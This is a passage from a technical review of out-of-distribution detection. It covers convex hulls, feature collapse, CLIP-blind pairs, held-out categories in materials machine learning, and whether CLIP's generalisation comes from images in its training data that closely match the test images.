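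Under this rule, the system never errs if the queries that share an answer fill a convex region, but it asks too often. The guaranteed upper bound on its total loss after $T$ queries grows like $(\ln T)^d$ in $d$ dimensions. Even with $d = 10$, and ignoring constant factors, this bound drops below $T$ only after about $3 \times 10^{15}$ queries, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. Réveillard and colleagues therefore added an adjustable threshold that lets the system guess outside the hull. This version outperformed the alternatives they tried on real question-answering data.

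Hulls also matter for a language model's vocabulary. The model stores a vector for each token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest design, it can never rank a token first if that token's vector is inside the hull of the others. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched for such tokens. They found none in seven language models and a few, mostly rare ones, in 13 of 143 translation models. It is unsurprising that so few vectors are inside the hull, since each has 256 to 1,024 numbers. These findings concern the vocabulary and do not show whether new texts resemble the training texts.

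A recent result on images seems to conflict with these findings. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINOv2, a model that learns image features without labels and produces a vector for each patch of an image. In a preliminary test, weighted averages of about ten observed vectors closely approximated other vectors. Because the match may not be exact, these other vectors may be close to the hull but outside it, as Yousefzadeh's test images were in the space of the 64 features.

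### Closeness to the training data

If a classifier does as well on a point just outside the hull as on one just inside, distance should be more informative than membership. Bonnasse-Gahot tested this in the 16-number coordinates, where about half of the test images were inside the hull. He used each image's hull membership and its distance to the nearest training image to predict whether the classifier would be right. Distance contributed most of the predictive power, while the effect of membership was unreliable across datasets and networks. Distance also predicted accuracy in the original 128 features, and did so more strongly for better classifiers. The main exceptions were simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly overall.

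Zeni and colleagues found much the same for predicted forces on atoms. They estimated the density of training data around each test point from the volume that its nearest training points occupy. Errors were larger where training points were sparser, but hull membership did not predict accuracy. The density estimate changed with the representation, and its exact relation to the error differed between materials and models, so a threshold set for one material or model would not carry over to another.

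Both studies used ordinary test points. Yousefzadeh also examined adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to make the classifier mislabel them. Standard attacks moved images closer to the training set's hull in the 64-feature space. One attack made the classifier mislabel a photograph as an airplane, yet it cut the photograph's distance to the hull from 0.85 to 0.64, making it more typical by that measure.

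Distance to the nearest decision boundary, measured in the same features, did distinguish these images from unaltered ones. Every one was closer to a boundary than any unaltered image, and the altered photograph was only 0.0001 away. But one of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so it stops almost as soon as it crosses a boundary. A search for the highest score can continue past it, and as the image moves farther away, closeness to the boundary stops being a warning sign.

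## Controlled tests: novel images that a network's features treat as familiar

Distance to the training data predicts accuracy fairly well on ordinary test images, which show the same kinds of things as the training images. Researchers have also run tests in which they choose what is new about the images, for example by holding back a whole category during training and showing it to the network afterwards. Since they know what changed, they can often work out why a detector missed it.

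### The house numbers of 2018

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then compared unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers using bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of values in the image. A lower score means higher density. The photographs averaged 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Over an image's 3,072 values, that gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number picture had a density around $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

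Two other kinds of generative model did the same. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Glow converts pixels into internal coordinates, so its density includes a Jacobian determinant. This term raised the density of the house numbers relative to the photographs, but the house numbers still had higher density when the determinant was the same for every image. For models with a constant determinant, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the learned density. The house numbers have a similar average to the photographs but vary less around it, much like the narrow source in Zhang and Wischik's example.

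Later explanations were that the pictures are simple, that the density estimate contains errors, or that these models tend to learn correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of content. Two papers examine whether density should be measured on something other than pixels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) tests density on a classifier's features instead of its images. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) found that density can match the best detectors when computed from a pretrained network's features. Moving to features also changes the assumed alternative, as any change of coordinates does.

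Li and colleagues doubt that better density models are the way to improve out-of-distribution detection, even in feature space. They fitted a normal distribution to the features of each ImageNet category, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance in steps towards one with equal variance in every direction. Detection of ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from categories outside the training set, improved at every step.

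A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data are normal with mean 0 and the novel data are normal with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true training density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because −2 and 2 have the same density even though novel inputs are mostly on the right. A model centred very far to the left fits the training data very poorly, but it ranks inputs by how far right they are, which raises the AUROC to 0.92, the best possible.

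Modelling irrelevant detail can also make novelty detection worse. Suppose half the training photographs show dogs, evenly divided among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, evenly divided among ten. A perfect model of breed frequencies gives each dog breed one hundredth the probability of each cat breed. Every dog then looks far more novel than every cat, which doesn't help to detect horses.

### A new class among the old features

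In their simplest test of a classifier, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks until it reached 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

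The classifier's confidence can be just as uninformative. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

Three classes are very few, so the researchers also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each network they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images, though a real detector has no access to the novel ones. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. With the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from internet-scale data, its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

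Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call this shortfall irreducible for any method that uses the same features, because a linear oracle can only draw a flat boundary. If novel features surrounded the familiar ones on every side, the oracle would fail and a distance-based detector could succeed. Still, the oracle beat the best of six detectors at every model size they compared, so its performance is a reasonable estimate of what the features allow.

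Separately, the detectors fall short of the oracle because irrelevant directions dilute the novelty. To measure this effect, the researchers computed principal components (the directions in which the data vary most) from familiar and novel images together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a common type of image network, it closed almost the whole gap to the oracle.

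This selection requires examples of the novel images, and it doesn't transfer to other kinds of novel images. The 32 components that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD images made it worse at detecting texture images and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. Two existing methods try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only training data, but they gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

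So a detector can miss a novel image because the features lack the necessary information, or because the distance gives that information too little weight. The features seem to lack the information in the case of the dogs, so changing the distance would probably not have helped much. When the information is present but underweighted, reweighting the features can help, but only if someone knows roughly what to look for.

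Confidence also did poorly at separating familiar images from novel ones in these tests. Li and colleagues found that it separated ImageNet photographs with several possible labels from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of about 0.6. For one class of striped textures, it did no better than chance. Across 14 networks and three novel datasets, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of novel ones.

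Similar failures occur in text. A language model had learned from sentences in many genres to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same 95% threshold, about 95% of examples based on image captions passed as familiar. The model may well judge many of these examples correctly, since the task and labels are the same, so accepting them isn't necessarily bad.

Estimating uncertainty about the model's parameters did not solve the problem either. In a test with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, these estimates became less useful for detection as the training set grew. More data narrowed the range of plausible parameters, and the results approached those of a single fitted model. The linear scorers in the theory had the same weakness.

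### Feature collapse and the bi-Lipschitz constraint

The dogs are an example of feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues described the problem in 2020, and most proposed remedies use a bi-Lipschitz constraint. It requires two positive constants, $K_L$ and $K_U$, such that for every pair of inputs

$$K_L\,d_I(x_1,x_2)\;\le\; d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big)\;\le\; K_U\,d_I(x_1,x_2).$$

Here $f$ is the feature map, $d_I$ is a distance between inputs, and $d_F$ is a distance between features. The left side prevents different inputs from having identical features, and the right side prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features far.

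Van Amersfoort and colleagues encouraged this behaviour by penalising gradients that were too large or too small. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses a method for residual networks that needs less computation. Each block of such a network adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most $\alpha$ times the distance between the inputs, with $\alpha$ below 1, then the block's outputs are between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$ times as far apart as its inputs. To keep $\alpha$ small, the method uses spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix during training to limit how much it can stretch any vector.

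The guarantee weakens quickly with depth, because the factors multiply. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and ten blocks, two inputs can end up 58 times as far apart in the features as they were originally, or a thousandth as far apart. Distinct inputs therefore can't map to identical features, though they can come very close. The proof also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, whereas most networks reduce the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that strictly preserving distances is impossible in practice and probably undesirable, so they treat the limit on stretching as a setting to tune.

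Their full system, SNGP, also replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. An ordinary last layer gives confident predictions for inputs far from the decision boundary, even if they are also far from all the training data. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, propose a simpler method, DDU, which keeps the ordinary last layer. DDU trains the network with spectral normalisation, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and flags inputs whose features have low density.

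The table gives the AUROCs that Mukhoti and colleagues report for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs with more categories than CIFAR-10.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities of an ordinary network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
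| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Class probabilities averaged over five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

House numbers are thus fairly easy for all five detectors, although the generative models of 2018 failed on them. ImageNet-O is much harder because its makers selected images that a standard classifier confidently mislabels. Class probabilities scored about 0.51 on it, which is practically the same as guessing. DDU scored 0.59 with one residual network and 0.63 with a wider one, but only 0.52 with an older design without residual connections.

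These comparisons change the features and the detector together, so they don't show how much the constraint contributes. In *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) varied the constraint separately and attributed most of the reduction in feature collapse to the residual connections. The full constraint improved detection on simple datasets such as handwritten digits, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or on images of tissue samples.

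The constraint also made the networks less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. For example, a classifier trained on plain digits did worse on coloured ones when the constraint forced its features to register colour. Discarding colour would have been correct for that task, but it would have hidden the fact that the coloured digits were new.

Charpentier and colleagues also tried training features from which a second network could reconstruct the input. Johansson and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for matching two data sources. Training for reconstruction did not reliably prevent collapse, and features that were useless for classification could still disappear.

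### Someone has to choose the distance

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, raise the more basic objection that the constraint preserves one particular distance between inputs, and a good distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance, which for images means distance between pixel values. Depending on the distance, a network may discard useful information or react too strongly to irrelevant changes.

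Brightening a 32-by-32 colour photograph by 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale changes all 3,072 values by 10, which puts the new image at a Euclidean distance of 554 from the original. Changing the values in a four-by-four patch by 50 instead gives a distance of only 346. If the patch is a lesion on a medical scan, the smaller change is the one that matters. The constraint guarantees that the lesion changes the features somewhat, but it allows the change in brightness to move them further.

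Liu and colleagues are aware of this. Their definition requires a "suitable" distance that reflects meaningful differences. For sentences, they suggest comparing meanings instead of counting changed words. But spectral normalisation doesn't supply such a distance, and if pixel distance did reflect meaning, a detector could use it directly.

Another approach is to preserve information without choosing a distance measure. Postels and colleagues discuss invertible networks, which cannot lose any information before their final classification step. But keeping all the information is not enough, because Glow is also invertible and still gave house numbers a higher density than photographs.

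Postels and colleagues also tested whether these methods' uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, using progressively altered images and simulated driving scenes. Many of the methods did poorly on this test, even though they were good at detecting novel datasets. For someone guarding a scorer, the poor results here may matter more than the good results on detection.

### How the scaling of features changes the verdict

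Even when the network is fixed, a simple rescaling of its features can change which images look novel. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, tested this by dividing each feature vector $z$ by a power of its own length before measuring Mahalanobis distance:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}} .$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the vectors unchanged, and setting $\beta = 1$ scales every vector to length 1, as in the earlier method Mahalanobis++. Like cosine similarity, scaling to length 1 hides any novelty that affects only a vector's length. But the lengths of familiar vectors can vary a lot, and removing that variation may make other novelties easier to detect.

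Which effect is stronger depends on the network. The researchers set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of novel images that were also accepted, averaged over five datasets. Scaling to length 1 lowered this share from 44% to 30% for one network but raised it from 53% to 58% for another. The best $\beta$ also varied between novel datasets and was sometimes negative.

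Across 15 networks, the average share was 41.5% without rescaling and 35.8% with the best $\beta$ for each case, but finding the best $\beta$ requires the novel images. Janiak and colleagues therefore trained a model on other novel datasets, never the one under test, to predict a good $\beta$ from the geometry of the familiar features. The predicted values lowered the average to 37.5%, about 70% of the possible improvement. This is encouraging, though the five datasets all contain photographs and may resemble each other more than they resemble other novel data.

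There was no general rule about which directions to keep, either. One transformer detected novel images best when the researchers used only the half of the directions in which familiar features vary least. Keeping only the directions in which those features vary most, a common way to simplify features, would have discarded the most useful ones.

### Different images with nearly the same embedding

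Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that CLIP fails to separate. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, and many systems use it to turn images into features. Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's features but below 0.6 in DINOv2's.

The differences are easy to see. For 150 pairs, the researchers wrote simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. Guessing would get both answers in a pair right 25% of the time. At the end of 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat that rate, and several systems that combined an image model with a language model fell below it.

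If a training set is full of left-facing dogs, a right-facing dog still looks typical in CLIP's features. A scorer built on those features would probably give both dogs almost the same score, even if its objective depends on which way the dog faces.

Nearly identical features can still contain a usable difference, however. In two examples from *CLIP-MoE* (2024), CLIP had to match pictures to statements. It matched two pictures of an alarm clock to the same statement, that the hour hand points at 10, but it matched each of two rabbit pictures to the statement about the other. Identical features would have led to the same choice for both rabbits, so their features must have differed. A modified encoder got most such cases right.

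Tong and colleagues also tested newer and larger models of the same type on 135 pairs, which they sorted into nine groups by how the two images differed. A model had to match both images in a pair correctly, so guessing would again succeed 25% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.5% | 19.3% |
| MetaCLIP, larger version | 80.6% | 25.2% |
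| EVA02, with 5 billion parameters | 82.0% | 33.3% |
| SigLIP | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| DFN | 83.4% | 39.3% |
| DFN, higher resolution | 84.4% | 34.8% |

Larger models and more training data clearly helped with only two kinds of difference, colour and the state an object is in. On orientation, the best model matched 4 of 15 pairs, about as many as guessing would. A model's ranking on ImageNet only roughly predicted its ranking on the pairs.

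These figures may exaggerate the progress since the original CLIP. As *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, the pairs were collected adversarially against that model, so CLIP's low score is partly a result of the selection. Pairs that SigLIP places close together would presumably lower SigLIP's score. Still, some of the weakness seems fixable, since *un²CLIP*'s fine-tuning method significantly improved several encoders on the same test.

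Switching to a different encoder has drawbacks too. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into a CLIP-based system, it answered more questions about visual details correctly but became worse at following instructions. Another option may be to use a different layer of CLIP. *VisualScratchpad* (2026), which still uses these pairs to study failures, finds that CLIP's early layers mostly encode colours and simple patterns, while later ones describe whole scenes. Early layers may therefore keep details that the final features blur, but also much of the pixel variation that a detector should ignore.

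### Showing the detector examples of novelty

Since no detector can succeed against every alternative, an obvious remedy is to supply examples of what to reject. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for "anything else" that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, presumably because they resemble cups, but it often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

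They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain on a large set of unrelated images. This improved detection of most novel datasets but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the familiar classes that were altered or came from a different source.

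Pretraining on a broad collection of images is a milder version of the same idea, and it generally helps. But in a comparison of 54 networks, detection of ImageNet-OOD was much better for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Those networks had already been trained on these images, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would detect a category that was also missing from pretraining.

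Researchers chose the kind of novelty in each of these tests in advance. The tests can identify causes of missed novelties, such as missing information or a poorly weighted distance, but they can't establish how often detectors miss novelties overall. With one standard ImageNet classifier, a threshold on the highest class score that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 54% of the textures, 70% of the iNaturalist photographs and 80% of ImageNet-OOD. An average of these last three numbers would depend on which datasets the researchers chose. The CLIP pairs give even less information about how often failures occur, because the researchers searched for failures and kept the ones they found.

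## Scientific benchmarks: held-out categories that turn out to be familiar

To test a model on something new, scientists often hold out a category that their field recognises, such as a chemical element, a type of crystal or a part of the world. These tests are closer to practice than the constructed ones, because a chemist may need predictions for an element that is missing from the data. But examples from a held-out category can still lie close to the training data in the model's representation, and in a large study of materials, this was true of most held-out categories.

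### Leaving out an element or a crystal symmetry

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests on three databases of simulated materials, the largest with about a million entries. Each test excluded one category of materials from the training data and used it as the test set. The categories were based on single elements, rows and columns of the periodic table, and crystal symmetry at three levels. Most of the analysis concerns formation energy, the energy change per atom when a compound forms from its elements. Compounds with lower formation energies tend to be more stable.

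The study measures accuracy mainly with R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average true value in the test set. Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

ALIGNN, a neural network that treats a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements in one database, despite having no examples of how those elements bond with others. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so for 68% of elements. A large dataset wasn't essential either. With only about 1,200 structures made from the six metals from chromium to copper, the tree model's R² on a held-out metal was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random test set.

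Generalizing to new symmetries was even easier. ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every held-out space group, the finest of the three levels of symmetry. Slightly stretching a cubic crystal changes its symmetry class but hardly moves its atoms, so a training set without cubic crystals can still contain crystals very similar to them.

The clear failures were compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, whose formation energies ALIGNN consistently overestimated. R² penalises such a bias heavily. If every prediction is too high by one standard deviation of the true values, R² is 0 even though the ranking is perfect. For oxygen compounds, the correlation between predicted and true energies was still 0.9, so the model could help rank them against each other. But in a search for stable materials of all kinds, the bias would make oxygen compounds look less stable than they are, and the search would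 miss good candidates.

### Statistically and representationally out of distribution

Li and colleagues explain the successes by separating two meanings of OOD. A test set is statistically OOD if at least one attribute is distributed differently than in the training set. It is representationally OOD if it lies outside the region that the training data cover in the model's representation. All of their held-out categories are statistically OOD by construction.

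To check for the second kind, they projected the features onto a plane with UMAP, a plotting method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then estimated the density of training points around each test point and counted the test point as covered if the density exceeded a fixed threshold.

| Held-out materials | Features | Share covered by the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds with magnesium | Learned by ALIGNN | 76% |
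| Compounds with oxygen | Learned by ALIGNN | 13% |
| Compounds with hydrogen | Learned by ALIGNN | 13% |
| Structures with five or more elements | Learned by ALIGNN | 92% |
| Compounds with any element from the fifth row | Hand-made descriptors | 93% |

Coverage also separated good predictions from bad ones within a category. Predictions for the few covered oxygen compounds had an R² above 0.9, while predictions for the others had an R² close to 0. Earlier work had presented success on structures with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. If the training data already cover 92% of these structures, success on them is weak evidence of such an ability.

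More training data also helped in some cases and hurt in others. For structures with five or more elements, errors fell steadily as the training set grew. For fluorine compounds, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 fluorine-free examples made poor predictions worse. For hydrogen compounds, increasing it from 10,000 to a million examples raised the average error fivefold. The hydrogen errors were centred near zero with the small training set but mostly positive with the large one. Perhaps the network had learned a relationship among other elements so precisely that it applied the same relationship to hydrogen, but Li and colleagues do not establish the cause.

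### An element as a token and as a set of properties

The study included a language model that predicts a material's energy from a written description. It was more accurate than the tree models on random test sets from the same database, but it did worst on most of the held-out elements. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because it reads each element as a text token. ALIGNN describes an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table. Magnesium shares many of these with other metals, so ALIGNN can apply what it learned from those metals to magnesium. A token works more like a one-hot code, which gives each element its own position in a list. Different elements have nothing in common in such a code, and the weights for the held-out element's position get no training signal.

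Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, tested this idea by changing only how ALIGNN encodes elements. When they held out oxygen, the average error was 2.83 electronvolts (eV) per atom with a one-hot code, 0.75 with ALIGNN's usual properties, and 0.92 with no information about the elements. The one-hot code was worse than no information for five of the six elements tested, presumably because the untrained weights added something arbitrary to each prediction. Reassigning the same property lists among the elements also changed the errors, so the errors depended on which elements shared properties, not just on the input's format. The experiment supports the explanation for the language model's failure but doesn't test it directly, since a language model may learn some chemistry from text.

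A few examples of the missing element made the choice of encoding almost irrelevant. For oxygen, the gap between the best and worst of three encodings shrank from 2.50 eV per atom to 0.05 after Zhao and Li added ten oxygen compounds to the training data. Correcting the old predictions with a fitted line achieved only part of the improvement. In a separate run with hydrogen, this correction reduced the error from 1.62 to 0.59, while retraining on the same ten compounds reduced it to 0.14. When searching a new region, measuring a few candidates there may therefore help more than refining the representation. However, the ten compounds were a random sample of the test category, and a search may move towards unusual members of it.

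### How far to trust the measure of coverage

The evidence that most held-out categories are familiar depends on how Li and colleagues judged coverage, and their method has three weaknesses. The projection may have made uncovered compounds look covered, and the density threshold is arbitrary. ALIGNN also learned its features by training on the same task without the missing element, so feature collapse could make that element's compounds look familiar, as it did for the dogs in the earlier example with cats.

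Feature collapse can't fully explain these results, because predictions were more accurate for covered compounds. But higher density went with lower error only on average. In the fifth-row test, some compounds in dense regions had large errors.

Xiao and Tadano (2026), in *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, avoided the projection by measuring distances in the full representation. They grouped compounds by the share of their atoms that belong to the missing element, then measured each group's distance from the training compounds by how far the points in one cloud must move to match the other. Compounds with a larger share of the missing element generally lay farther away and had larger errors, in both a learned representation and a hand-made one. This supports the link between coverage and error, though again only for averages. It also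 shows that "contains magnesium" is a crude category, because a compound with a trace of magnesium may differ little from one with none.

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) report a less favourable result in *MOOD*. They tested 15 novelty detectors on features from four kinds of materials network, including ALIGNN. The networks predicted five properties, and the held-out groups were chemical classes such as oxides and symmetry classes such as cubic crystals. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

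A poor AUROC may matter less than it seems to, because in 111 of the 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group, the network was at least as accurate on the held-out group as on familiar materials. A detector that treats such a group as familiar gets a poor AUROC, but it might still suit someone who wants to catch a scorer's bad predictions. Where accuracy fell, the best detector tended to do better when the drop was larger. Even so, rejecting the inputs that a detector flagged as most novel closed at most 37% of the gap between random rejection and always rejecting the worst predictions first.

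For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups could not use the features to tell the groups apart, including when their compositions clearly differed. Yu and colleagues conclude that the networks discard the differences because they don't need them to predict these properties. For example, bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, may depend mostly on density and the average stiffness of bonds.

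The conclusion is plausible for some groups, but the result is surprisingly strong. The network's last layer computes its prediction from these features. If they contain no information about group membership, the predicted values must have almost the same distribution inside and outside the group, which is unlikely for so many chemical classes. An error in processing the features is worth ruling out. Even without an error, coverage in features trained to predict one property is weak evidence of coverage for another.

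### Different representations have different neighbours

If a representation determines which compounds are close, it should also affect which training examples are useful for a missing element. Xiao and Tadano tested this with an encoder pretrained to predict energies and forces between atoms. For each element, they measured the average shift in a compound's features as the element's share of the atoms rises. They called two elements similar if their shifts point in similar directions. For copper, the six most similar elements were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium. The encoder's initial element vectors, before it combines information from neighbouring atoms, gave a different list that included iron, vanadium and manganese.

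The hand-made descriptors are built mainly from properties of the elements. A ranking by the similarity of those properties correlated only moderately (0.46) with the encoder's ranking.

The researchers then removed all compounds of the six elements that the encoder ranked highest and trained new predictors on 10,000 of the remaining compounds. They tested these predictors on compounds in which the missing element made up more than 40% of the atoms. In the largest database, the removal raised the average error in formation energy by 100 to 110 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. Removing the elements ranked 11th to 16th changed the error by less than 5 meV per atom, although the training sets were the same size. Removing the six elements with the most similar properties also raised the error, but by less than removing the encoder's top six.

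For predictors that used the hand-made descriptors, similarity of properties was a good guide to which elements mattered. Removing the six most similar elements raised the error by 55 to 100 meV per atom. The most useful training data therefore depend partly on the representation the scorer uses.

Neither ranking fully explained which elements were difficult. Oxygen and fluorine scored fairly high on similarity of properties, so someone relying on that measure would have underestimated the risk. The encoder gave them lower scores, but it did not rank hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine in order of their errors. The encoder's pretraining data almost certainly included compounds of the missing elements, so an element could be missing from the predictor's training data without being new to the representation.

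The choice of representation also matters for shifts between whole datasets. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) compared encoders that turn a whole table of data into a single vector. On nine prediction tasks, they measured the cosine distance between the familiar and shifted test data, then checked whether larger distances went with larger drops in accuracy. The rank correlation ranged from −0.15 to 0.93, depending on the encoder. Nine tasks are too few to rank the encoders reliably, but the results show that whether cosine distance tracks the drop in accuracy can depend on the representation.

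### Physical variables and embeddings in satellite images

When two representations disagree about which inputs are novel, one can compare how well each predicts the model's failures. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model pretrained on satellite images from 250,000 locations and used to map burn scars, floods and landslides. The paper counted a map as a failure if the map's F1 score, which combines missed areas and false alarms, fell below a threshold.

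They used three kinds of warning sign:

- **Physical variables and location.** The variables included elevation, slope, snow and forest cover, each expressed as a percentile of the pretraining data. A further measure recorded how many pretraining images came from nearby.
- **Embedding distance.** The researchers grouped the pretraining embeddings into 64 clusters and measured how far a new image lay from the nearest cluster centre, both in itself and relative to the other centres.
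- **Task uncertainty.** Several copies of the mapping model made separate predictions, and the researchers measured how uncertain each one was and how much they disagreed.

A small decision tree learned to predict failures from these signs. The table shows how well it ranked failures as riskier than successes on new images, measured by AUROC.

| Warning signs | Burn scars | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
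| Physical variables and location | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Embedding distance | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Task uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Embedding distance and task uncertainty | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The physical variables were close to useless alone and slightly harmful in combination. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues call this the "Input Paradox" and suggest that the variables add noise when data are scarce. Scarcity may explain the result on the landslide task, which had only 225 training images and 68 test images, but the flood task had about 39,000 training images. The choice of scale doesn't explain the results either, because percentiles avoid the problem with the steel rods. More likely, floods are often hard to map for reasons other than unusual terrain.

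The researchers keep the physical variables because people can understand them. An analyst can check a warning about steep slopes but can do little with a distance between embeddings. This is a reasonable argument for showing reviewers the variables, but not for relying on them to decide which maps to reject.

Embedding distance helped clearly with burn scars, slightly with landslides and not at all with floods. Task uncertainty was the best single indicator on all three tasks. It has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from models trained on the task, while the embedding comes from general pretraining. It would fail if those models all made the same error.

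### CLIP without the images that resemble the test

Studies of CLIP can reach different conclusions depending on which kind of similarity researchers remove. CLIP recognises sketches much better than classifiers trained only on ImageNet's photographs. This may be because its training data, collected from the web, contain images very similar to the test sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found each test sketch's nearest neighbour in ImageNet. They then deleted every image from CLIP's training set that was closer to the sketch than that neighbour, removing 8.3 million of about 201 million images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The researchers would have expected about 14%, based on models trained on ImageNet alone. They concluded that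 close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

They measured closeness by cosine similarity in the features of a CLIP model. A larger CLIP model gave similar results, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. But both models may miss some of the same similarities, so images that resemble a test sketch in those ways could have stayed in the training set.

A bigger problem was that the training set still contained sketches of other things. A model trained on a sketch of a cat still learns how sketches look, even if that sketch is far from every test sketch of a dog. The 2023 paper acknowledged this and did not claim to test CLIP on a wholly new style. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) attempted such a test. The team labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from "renditions"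 such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The earlier study had removed close matches to six test sets from one of its training sets, but that training set still contained more than 11 million renditions.

The researchers then trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
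|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample from the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training set, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Putting them back restored the accuracy (second row), so the loss wasn't due to some other effect of filtering the web collection. The two studies are compatible because individual test sketches can be new even when their style is familiar. Training on the style helped CLIP much more than training on close matches to the test images.

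But familiar parts don't guarantee success on a new combination. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that training on a variety of styles helps, but that including a style doesn't always improve recognition of new classes in that style. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on datasets measured as less similar to ImageNet.

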